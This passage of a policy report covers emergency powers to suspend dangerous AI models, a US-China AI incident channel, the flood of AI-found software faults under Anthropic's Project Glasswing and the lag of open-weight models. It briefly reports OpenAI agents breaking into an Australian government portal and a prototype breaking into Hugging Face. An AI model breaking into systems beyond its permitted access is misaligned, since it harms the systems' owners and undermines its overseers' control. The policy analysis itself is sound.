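| Fund repair | a small federal fund for major cyber incidents, created in 2021 | a reserve of security companies under the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 |

The funding in the last row is mainly for responding to an attack, so neither government has a ready budget for repairing vulnerable software across a whole economy. The largest gap is that neither has a power designed to make cloud companies find and remove copies of a model. An order to the developer may have no effect once the model runs on rented machines.

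### What governments use in a crisis

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, finds that governments seldom fill such gaps once the danger is obvious to everyone. Crises tend to bring existing mechanisms into use through rapid policy changes and rarely produce new ones.

It gives several precedents. American officials had drafted a complete plan to gradually reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to agree on it. The draft sped up agreement in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. During WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, technical experts in different countries worked together outside normal diplomatic channels. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made more use of technical expertise they already had, and forensic accountants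 uncovered frauds that reformers used as evidence.

These cases support the finding less firmly than Chatham House suggests. No sudden emergency caused the Kigali Amendment, so it mainly shows that a draft saves time once governments want to agree. The draft didn't make them want to, and it went unused for years. Chatham House also leaves out drafts that nobody ever used. Another of its examples, the hotline between Moscow and Washington, counts against the finding, because the two governments set it up in response to the Cuban missile crisis. But the hotline came too late to help in that crisis, so the finding still seems sound for the first week of an emergency.

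Chatham House sets three conditions for an agreement kept ready for emergencies. Governments must settle its purpose, main duties and language in advance. It must be modular, so that they can adopt the part on biological weapons without the part on financial markets. Existing bodies must be able to enforce it, because a new inspectorate would take too long to build.

In a column for The Progressive, a student who interviewed AI safety researchers calls for draft bills that legislators could pass as soon as the politics allow, and for a power, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. Draft bills can help with compensation, new agencies and repair funds in the months after a crisis. But they still need a vote, and the EU's Digital Omnibus took 250 days even with an urgent deadline. Acting in the first hours requires a power that is already in force, even if nobody has ever used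 it.

Emergency legislation drafted in advance goes out of date, and a frightened legislature may pass it without reading it closely. Each draft should have a named owner who checks once a year that the agencies and companies it mentions still exist. Publishing the draft would let critics object to excessive powers before an emergency.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to build such a mechanism. In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. This promised to end a two-year freeze, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the president's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. The Chinese government's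 version is nearly identical but refers to "AI incidents"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments could use such a channel to explain accidents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. In the same article, Stephen Wu, an investor, asks what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

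Neither question had a public answer by late November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the two governments were still establishing a direct line for prompt warnings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, 55 days after the announcement. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication about AI safety risks, but does not mention a working channel.

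Bessent has since said the two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Without a written text, an officer on night duty can't apply the agreement.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, offers a more detailed design. It proposes routine exchanges, a notification procedure and a joint review after each incident. It adapts the format of the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea, and would use the existing defence telephone link for military cases. This follows Chatham House's advice to build on what already works.

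Without settling their wider rivalry, the two governments could make the channel useful by agreeing on three or four examples of reportable incidents, staffing both ends at all hours and placing a test call every month. But a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI needed about 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia, and even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning during that time. Each government therefore first needs the power to compel information at home.

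### The case against broad emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. It cited a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. A public this worried might put up little resistance if an official declared an AI emergency on weak evidence.

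Many American states already have emergency powers. Legislators wrote the laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato worries that a governor could use these powers to make sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes to how people develop and use AI.

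Cato's evidence comes from the pandemic. In Michigan, a 1945 law let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, while a 1976 law ended emergencies after 28 days unless the legislature extended them. When legislators refused to extend the Covid-19 emergency, the governor relied on the older law until the state's supreme court struck it down. In Pennsylvania, voters amended the constitution in 2021 so that declarations lapse after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. Cato complains that states acted only after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms reactive and more partisan than they needed to be.

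It proposes four limits for AI emergencies:

- **Trigger:** a governor needs objective findings that others can verify, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's own warning is not enough.
- **Approval:** a declaration lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration:** it expires after a fixed time, and each renewal needs a new vote and new evidence.
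- **Scope:** the law lists which powers apply to AI incidents and excludes the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Cato responds to the objection that emergencies demand speed by noting that a governor could still act in the first hours. This is convincing for the limits on approval and duration, which take effect only later, but less so for the trigger. An independent body may need days to examine a model, and Cato's example of a suitable finding is an AI system disrupting the power grid, when harm has already begun. The limit on scope also has a drawback, because seizing a data centre might be the only way to stop a system whose operator refuses to cooperate.

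Winter and Bullock agree with Cato about the danger of abuse, but put more trust in oversight by elected politicians. Such oversight works poorly when an elected politician is the one abusing the power. They also suggest legally restricting governments to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This could stop an official from using AI to carry out an abuse, but the official could still sign an unlawful shutdown order without using AI.

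### What a false alarm costs

In June, Anthropic objected that a narrow way around one safeguard did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days before the order, the company had itself called for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks. But it complained that officials had acted without a fair process based on facts. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

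Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what those days cost, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that leaving a dangerous model running would cause $400 million of damage a day. Suspending a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%, since 5% of $400 million is $20 million. If the chance were just above 5% each time, about 19 of every 20 suspension orders would turn out to be unnecessary, but the government would still have been right to issue all of them.

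Now suppose officials put the chance at 10% when they sign the order, then lower it to 2% after a closer look three days later. Keeping the model off would then prevent an expected $8 million of damage a day but cost $20 million a day, so they should lift the order. A false alarm that ends after three days costs $60 million, and one that lasts 19 days costs $380 million. Quick review saves far more money here than a stricter test at the start would, and it doesn't delay the response to a real danger.

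If most emergency orders issued in good faith prove unnecessary, abuse is hard to detect, because an unnecessary order is not evidence of bad faith. A court or legislature can judge officials only by what they knew when they signed an order, which is a strong reason to require officials to record that information when they sign.

False alarms also do harm that is harder to measure in money. Hospitals and security teams lose tools they rely on. Developers may report less if they expect a report to lead to a shutdown, and people may take the next order less seriously.

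### A model clause

A national legislature could adapt the following invented clause, which combines Cato's limits with powers that Chatham House recommends, such as rapid demands for data and temporary restrictions on operations.

1. **Finding.** The minister may issue an order after finding in writing that a named AI system is causing deaths or serious disruption to essential services, or is likely to do so within 30 days, and that no milder measure would work in time. The national AI institute must publish its own finding within 72 hours.
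2. **Scope.** The order may require named companies to provide information, suspend the system or stop supplying it with computing power. It may not seize property or suspend other laws. Officials may not use another emergency power for the same purpose.
3. **Duration.** The order ends after 72 hours unless the institute supports the finding, and after 14 days in any case.
4. **Renewal.** Only the legislature may extend the order, for up to 30 days at a time, by a recorded vote on new evidence. The minister may not issue a second order on the same facts.
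5. **Judicial review.** The minister must publish the order and its legal basis within 24 hours. Anyone it harms may go to court, which must rule within five days. The order stays in force until then.
6. **Compensation.** The state pays direct losses if the institute or a court rejects the finding, unless the company hid relevant information or broke a safety law.

The word "likely" in the finding lets the minister act quickly, without waiting for deaths. It also makes the power easier to abuse, because almost any capable model is likely to do something harmful eventually. The 30-day limit and the independent second finding reduce that risk. The clause departs from Cato by letting a developer's own warning justify the first 72 hours of emergency powers. A company that reports losing control of its model is giving evidence against its own interest, so its warning deserves some trust.

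Chatham House proposes that emergency powers start automatically under conditions that the law defines. This is faster still and leaves less room for favouritism, but a faulty test could shut down a service that hospitals use. An automatic start seems reasonable for demands for information, which do little harm if the alarm is false, but someone should have to sign the order for a shutdown. The institute also needs independence from the minister, since both belong to the same government. Its director should have a fixed term, so that the minister can't replace one who disagrees.

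A narrow scope makes the power harder to misuse but may leave out the measure that an unfamiliar emergency requires. The clause therefore describes the harm rather than the model's size or cost, given what happened to the threshold in SB 1047. Requiring an order to name the system and the companies prevents an order against "all advanced AI". It also slows the pursuit of copies, since officials must amend the order each time a copy appears at another cloud company. The ban on using other emergency powers draws on Michigan's experience, where a careful limit in one law achieved little while an older law without limits remained available.

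The clause would have required an independent finding on the order of 12 June 2026 by the evening of 15 June. Without a vote in Congress, the order would have ended on 26 June, four days before the government withdrew it. Pennsylvania's 21-day limit would have made no difference, because it would have expired on 3 July. A shorter limit protects better against an order that drags on, but a legislature in recess may not be able to meet in time. It should therefore arrange beforehand to vote remotely.

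Ending the order by default matters especially in the United States. Since the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision of 1983, the president has been able to veto any vote by Congress to cancel an executive action. If the order continued until Congress stopped it, the president could keep it in force with the support of a third of either chamber, whereas this clause requires a majority in both.

Judicial review would be weakest in the first days, when judges know least and usually defer to the government on national security. Publishing the order at least lets a company challenge its legal basis, which outsiders could not properly assess in June. Judges can examine secret evidence in private. If a lawsuit suspended the order automatically, a company could restart a dangerous model by filing one, so the clause makes the company wait up to five days.

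Compensation makes companies more willing to obey an order and gives the finance ministry a reason to ask whether the order is still necessary. It may also make a minister hesitate when delay is dangerous. In the example above, a false alarm that ended after three days would cost the state up to $60 million, which a government could pay from a reserve fund set up in advance. The money should come from the central budget, because charging the minister's own department might discourage orders that turn out to be right.

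## Repairing software as fast as faults are found

A government can order a company to switch off a model, but the software faults the model has found remain until someone writes a patch and the owners of the affected machines install it. In 2026 AI systems began to find such faults much faster than people could repair them. The people who find faults, software vendors and distributors already worked by agreed rules, so 2026 is a good test of how functioning institutions cope with a capability jump.

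### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious faults unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the fault.

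Anthropic wanted the organisations behind the most important software to repair it before attackers had a similar tool. It gave the model to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members of the project search for faults in their own code and in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

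Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Members can use the credits to write patches as well as to find faults, but the credits are worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to the groups that support the people receiving the fault reports.

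The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs to discuss the danger. Such a meeting can warn banks quickly, but each bank still has to repair its own software. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch faults that Mythos had found.

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 faults of high or critical severity. It concluded that progress in software security now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch faults, rather than how fast they could find them.

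In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding faults, noted that almost none of the reported faults had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. His first point matters less to the people doing the repairs, because a fault takes the same work to fix whichever model found it.

### Where the queue formed

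Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source faults that its models find. One of six outside security firms reproduces a suspected fault, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The report goes privately to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the code. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Faults |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a fault | 37,966 |
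| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |

The suspected faults were waiting in two queues. About 28,000 had been neither reviewed by a firm nor sent to a maintainer, and another 4,458 were with maintainers but had no known patch. The numbers can't be read as successive steps of one process, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review.

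Anthropic calls human review the limiting step. It could pay for more reviewers, but the backlog of reported faults waiting for maintainers to fix them would then grow faster, and in May some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Leaving faults unreviewed isn't safe either, since anyone with a comparable model may also find them.

The security company Tuskira measured the second queue in the spring. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but they received about 25 confirmed faults a day and released only about 1.5 credited fixes. Anthropic's later totals imply roughly 20 reports and three fixes a day between then and November. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need about four years to repair the outstanding faults, even if they received no more reports.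 The actual time is probably shorter, because some maintainers fix faults without announcing it and some reports will need no fix.

Anthropic also said in May that a serious fault took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only finished repairs, and maintainers had finished 75 of 530 by then.

The patch then has to reach users, which Anthropic's totals don't cover. Tuskira estimates that a large company installs a fix three to five months after the private report. A single fault in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can affect 18 or more packages that distributors have to rebuild. Companies then commonly test an ordinary patch for two to six weeks.

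By convention, people who find a software fault publish its details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. A slow company may therefore still be running the faulty version weeks after the details are published. Keeping the details secret before publication also protects users less than it used to. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can work out a fault from clues that are already public.

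### How far to trust the totals

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, gives a much less flattering account of the project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He traced 442 CVE records (numbered entries in the shared public list of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. These were about 0.5% of the year's total, and he knew of only two that attackers had used. He also counted 217 faults marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with the 629 patches reported in Anthropic's summary. On either count, at least about seven-eighths of the reported faults had no known patch.

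Both counts cover only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, points out that the ledger omits faults that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The public record may therefore leave out the project's most successful part.

Garrity's doubts about accuracy are harder to dismiss. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported the fault or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).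 Results for other projects may be better, because experts had already searched curl unusually thoroughly.

In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported faults. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many were duplicates of its other findings. Anthropic had already sent these duplicates to maintainers.

### Firefox and SharePoint

Mozilla found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. With Mythos, a later Anthropic model, it found 271 and fixed them for Firefox 150, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic's progress report gives the same figure.

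Mozilla was unusually well placed to do this. It owns the code, decides when to release a new version and can deliver updates automatically, so it controls nearly every step. Its engineers also connected the model to their existing testing system. Schneier (2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. One reader commented that the post made them realise they had not bothered to update one of their copies of Firefox.

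Microsoft has far more money than Mozilla but also far more old code. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained slides and viewed a recording from an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May. They showed that in April alone Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important faults, nearly eight a day, in SharePoint, which governments and companies use to manage documents. The total across Microsoft's popular products was in the hundreds, and most of these faults still had no patch at the time of the meeting.

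The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical faults first, start on the important ones in August and then move to roughly 300 moderate ones. An important fault from April could therefore wait four months before anyone began to fix it. ProPublica had earlier reported that Microsoft's group for handling vulnerability reports was understaffed because the company prefers to put its best engineers on new products that earn money. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had invested heavily in people and AI tools for sorting the faults, but declined to say how many it had since patched.

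Software companies usually repair the worst faults first. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, thinks this may lead them to underestimate the danger, because several minor faults can add up to a serious one. He wants companies to assign staff to faults of every severity.

An attack that depends on four separate faults fails once the owner repairs any of them. If a team fixed half of its minor faults at random, only about 6% of the combinations of four would remain. But a large product contains many combinations, so a team should prefer fixes that break several of them.

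### What a report costs a volunteer

OpenSSL, an open-source project, makes encryption software that much of the internet relies on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the project says its security inbox went from about nine messages a month in 2025 to as many as 70. Over twelve months it received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a CVE record. The rest took about as much expert attention, because proving that nobody can exploit a fault is often harder than confirming that somebody can.

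Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick. If the average is one working day, assessing 70 reports a month would keep more than three engineers busy full-time. Stenberg adds that better reports take longer to assess and rarely contain a fix.

Different people also run the same tools on the same code and report the same faults. Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux operating system, said in May that duplicate reports had made the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

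Some projects responded by accepting fewer reports. curl stopped paying rewards for them early in the year. On 1 October Google stopped accepting new submissions to its reward programme for open-source software (TechRadar, *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, 2026). It will reassess the programme in early 2027. These changes reduce the number of worthless reports but also remove a reason for careful people to look for faults and report them.

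Companies that scan their own code can repair it more easily. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a separate scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own code, without having to rely on volunteers or go through a disclosure process.

### The cost of starting late

It matters how soon extra repair capacity arrives. Suppose a team can fix 100 faults a month and starts receiving 400, so its queue grows by 300 a month. Once it hires enough people to fix 600 a month, the queue shrinks by 200 a month. Each month of delay in hiring therefore adds a month and a half to the time needed to clear the queue.

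| | New staff after six months | New staff after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Longest queue | 1,800 faults | 300 faults |
| Time to clear it | nine months | six weeks |
| Time with a queue | 15 months | two and a half months |
| Total waiting time | 13,500 fault-months | 375 fault-months |

A fault-month is one fault left unrepaired for one month. If the team hires the same number of people but starts five months later, the queue holds six times as many faults and lasts six times as long, so the total exposure in fault-months is 36 times as great.

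The team also needs spare capacity until the queue is cleared. If it had hired only enough people to fix 400 faults a month, the queue would have stopped growing but never shrunk. Once the queue is gone, the capacity to fix another 200 faults a month goes unused, and a finance director will want to cut it. Sharing reserve engineers among several organisations would help only if their queues built up at different times, which they didn't in 2026.

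Real teams can also reduce the number of reports they have to handle. If a quarter of the 400 reports are duplicates and a shared register removes them, the queue grows by 200 a month instead of 300, which gives the team more time to hire.

### What can be ready beforehand

Institutions had some warning in February, when FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 59,000 CVE records for 2026 but considered 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) quotes one of the forecasters as saying that the difference between preparing for 30,000 and preparing for 100,000 is strategic as well as operational. An organisation that planned only for the central estimate would have been understaffed by the autumn.

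**Paying maintainers** is the most obvious preparation, because an engineer who already knows the code can judge a report much faster than a newcomer. The money available was small compared with the task. Anthropic's $4 million, divided equally among the 680 projects it has sent reports to, would have given each less than $6,000.

**Reserve engineers** from outside an organisation take time to become useful. The organisation can sign contracts, complete background checks and show them its systems before it needs them. It should also have them repair a few minor faults each year, or they will spend the first weeks of a crisis learning how to build the software.

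A shared register would let people who find a fault check whether someone had already reported it. It would have to be private, because a list of unrepaired faults is very useful to an attacker. Anthropic's ledger publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which the company can later use to prove what it knew and when. These fingerprints don't help to find duplicates, because descriptions of the same fault in different words produce different fingerprints.

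In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, intended as a clearinghouse for receiving vulnerability reports and coordinating patches. At least five industry projects appeared within about two months, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Nearly all of these efforts began after reports had started to pile up. Based on how queues build up, the same clearinghouse would have prevented much more harm if it had been running in March.

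**Automatic updates** shorten the last step but carry their own risk. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault led to the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations for hurrying to apply several patches at once.

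The evidence for this is thin. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's failure to patches for PHP, a programming language used to build many websites. But Microsoft blamed its own outage on a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said AI was not involved.

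More patches will cause more failures unless testing improves. If one patch in 500 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 130 a month will have an outage about every four months. At 640 a month, it will have more than one every month. It can limit the damage by sending each patch to a small share of its machines first, waiting a day, and keeping a tested way to undo the change. Even a day may be too long if attackers are already using the fault, so someone needs the authority to skip the wait.

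Tuskira suggests four questions for deciding how urgent a patch is: whether the faulty code actually runs, who can reach the machine, whether there are signs of an attack, and whether existing protection already blocks it. Tuskira sells security products, but the questions are sensible and an organisation can use them without buying any. It can answer them quickly only if it has an up-to-date list of its machines and the software on them. Keeping such a list is worthwhile whether or not AI capability jumps suddenly.

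### Devices that nobody can patch

Some equipment will never get a fix. Supermarkets use a controller called XWEB EVO to run a whole store's refrigeration. Its maker, Copeland, has released no patches since March, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck published 14 faults in the device, and its decoy machines recorded the first attempt to exploit one an hour and 40 minutes after the details reached the American vulnerability database.

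The French government's cyber response team had found XWEB controllers among the equipment that attackers compromised when they sabotaged refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets. France attributes the sabotage to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck says the attempts on its decoys came from unconnected opportunists.

The owner of a device whose maker has stopped issuing patches can only keep it away from attackers or replace it. Clubic advises planning for its replacement and never connecting it directly to the internet. Isolation protects against faults that nobody has found yet, but it fails if a technician later opens a connection for convenience. A hospital or water company could start by listing every such device, with a replacement date and the name of someone who can disconnect it. It could also require suppliers of new equipment to promise patches for as long as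 it expects to use the equipment.

Publishing faults in a device that nobody will repair is a hard choice because it alerts attackers as well as owners. Warning known customers a few weeks earlier would help, but only the maker or its dealers may know who the customers are.

### Who received the model

Critics of restricted access could point to obvious gaps in the launch group, which had one bank and no hospital, water company or electricity supplier. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it acknowledges that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented until then. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. After the expansion, the group had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of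 those.

On the day of the launch, Willison called the restriction bad news for everyone who was not a trusted partner and said he would have liked OpenAI involved. OpenAI later offered its own programmes for defenders. In October, Anthropic replaced its arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Being left out affects some groups more than others. A small hospital writes little software and benefits most when its suppliers repair theirs, so giving the model to one large supplier may protect thousands of hospitals. Being left out was more serious for makers of specialised equipment, for countries whose governments use locally written software, and for volunteer projects that had to apply for access.

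It is debatable whether a company should make this choice, but in April nobody else was ready to. A government would first have needed a list of the software its people depend on most, while Anthropic could start within days. Still, the launch group included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models, and those left out had no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent organisation might be better placed to do such work in the medium term.

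A public body could prepare by keeping a list of critical software, ranked by how many people would suffer if it failed. It should also ask each organisation how many faults it can repair in a month, because giving a powerful fault-finding tool to an organisation that can't make repairs mainly adds to its backlog.

### Whether defence wins in the long run

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that the faults in a program are finite and that defenders can now find them all. A program's owner can search it before release, with full access to the code, and needs to fix each fault only once. Attackers have to find a fault that the owner missed. If both sides have the same tools, the owner should have the advantage.

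The argument is strongest for a program like Firefox, which has an active owner and automatic updates. It is weaker for software that changes quickly, since every new feature can bring new faults. FIRST warns in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) that AI assistants now write many short-lived programs whose flaws never enter any public database. Even a finite number of faults can be very large. Opus 4.6 found 22 faults in Firefox, and a stronger model found 271 more within months.

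Duplicate reports offer a rough way to test Holley's claim. Suppose one team finds 100 faults in a program, and a second team working independently finds 80, including 40 that the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 200. If the overlap grows with each new search, the undiscovered faults are running out. But teams that use the same model tend to find the same faults, so this method tends to underestimate the total when they do. The better test is to run each new model on code that its owner has already repaired.

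Even if defenders eventually win, they first have to get through the dangerous transition Schneier warned about. Its length depends mainly on the queues, and for devices without patches it lasts until someone disconnects them.

### Repair in November 2026

VulnCheck's count of CVE records for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with another count, which had reached 97,664 by the next morning, up from 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, FIRST had still expected about 66,000 for the year. Some of the increase came from two large cataloguers adding old records, but VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching for vulnerabilities with AI.

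Vendors are fixing far more vulnerabilities than they were a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. A Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11 a year earlier, and Google's own staff had found 401 of the 433. Microsoft disclosed more than 600 in July, and Clubic reports that it fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October.

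Attackers have so far used only a small share of the faults, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck, the same as before. If that share held while the number of faults doubled, attackers would still use twice as many. VulnCheck has added 1,363 faults to its list of exploited faults this year, but the US government's list showed no increase in July. Attackers are also using faults sooner after publication. VulnCheck's median time to first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

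In June the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for patching. It now tells organisations to start with faults that attackers are exploiting and with machines that anyone can reach from the internet. This is a sensible way to ration scarce labour, though it leaves a growing number of less urgent faults unpatched.

People close to the work disagree about what comes next. In early November Torvalds saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was only months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Torvalds can see how many patches reach Linux, while Anthropic has about 28,000 suspected faults that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

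## Gaining time through restricted release and pauses

Volunteers who need years to fix the faults already reported to them would be safer if attackers had to wait longer for tools as good as Mythos. A developer can delay attackers' access by restricting who may use a new model or by training the next one later, and a government can require either.

### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. The term comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner observes that training the best model costs more every year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip just a couple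 of years later.

A government that wanted to keep a fixed ability, such as breaking into a power grid, from criminals forever would have to watch more people and machines each year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though inspectors can track the enriched uranium that bombs depend on.

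Toner expects dangerous abilities to spread and wants society to use the time before they do. Operators of critical infrastructure could learn what attacks to expect, security companies could build defensive tools with the best models, and governments could plan the recovery. She sees two ways to get more time. Developers can delay wide release a little, and better forecasts can let people start preparing before the capability exists.

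Her proposal resembles earlier work on societal adaptation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. For ransomware, a government could avoid some attacks by prosecuting the gangs, while a hospital could defend itself by patching its machines and remedy the damage by restoring its records from offline copies.

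Toner doubts that the buffer will be enough if several threats arrive within a few years. A new technique might also make models that people already have much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face did its damage before anyone outside OpenAI could use it, so delaying its spread would not have helped.

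### How far open models lag

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it, so a capability becomes widely available no later than the release of the first open-weight model that has it. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long institutions have to prepare before a capability spreads.

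Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag on its general index at four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, so the same index gives two different estimates of the lag.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models on 70 short tasks and on practice networks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) rated its hacking ability about level with that of a model from February and its overall ability about level with that of one from December.

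| Tester | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
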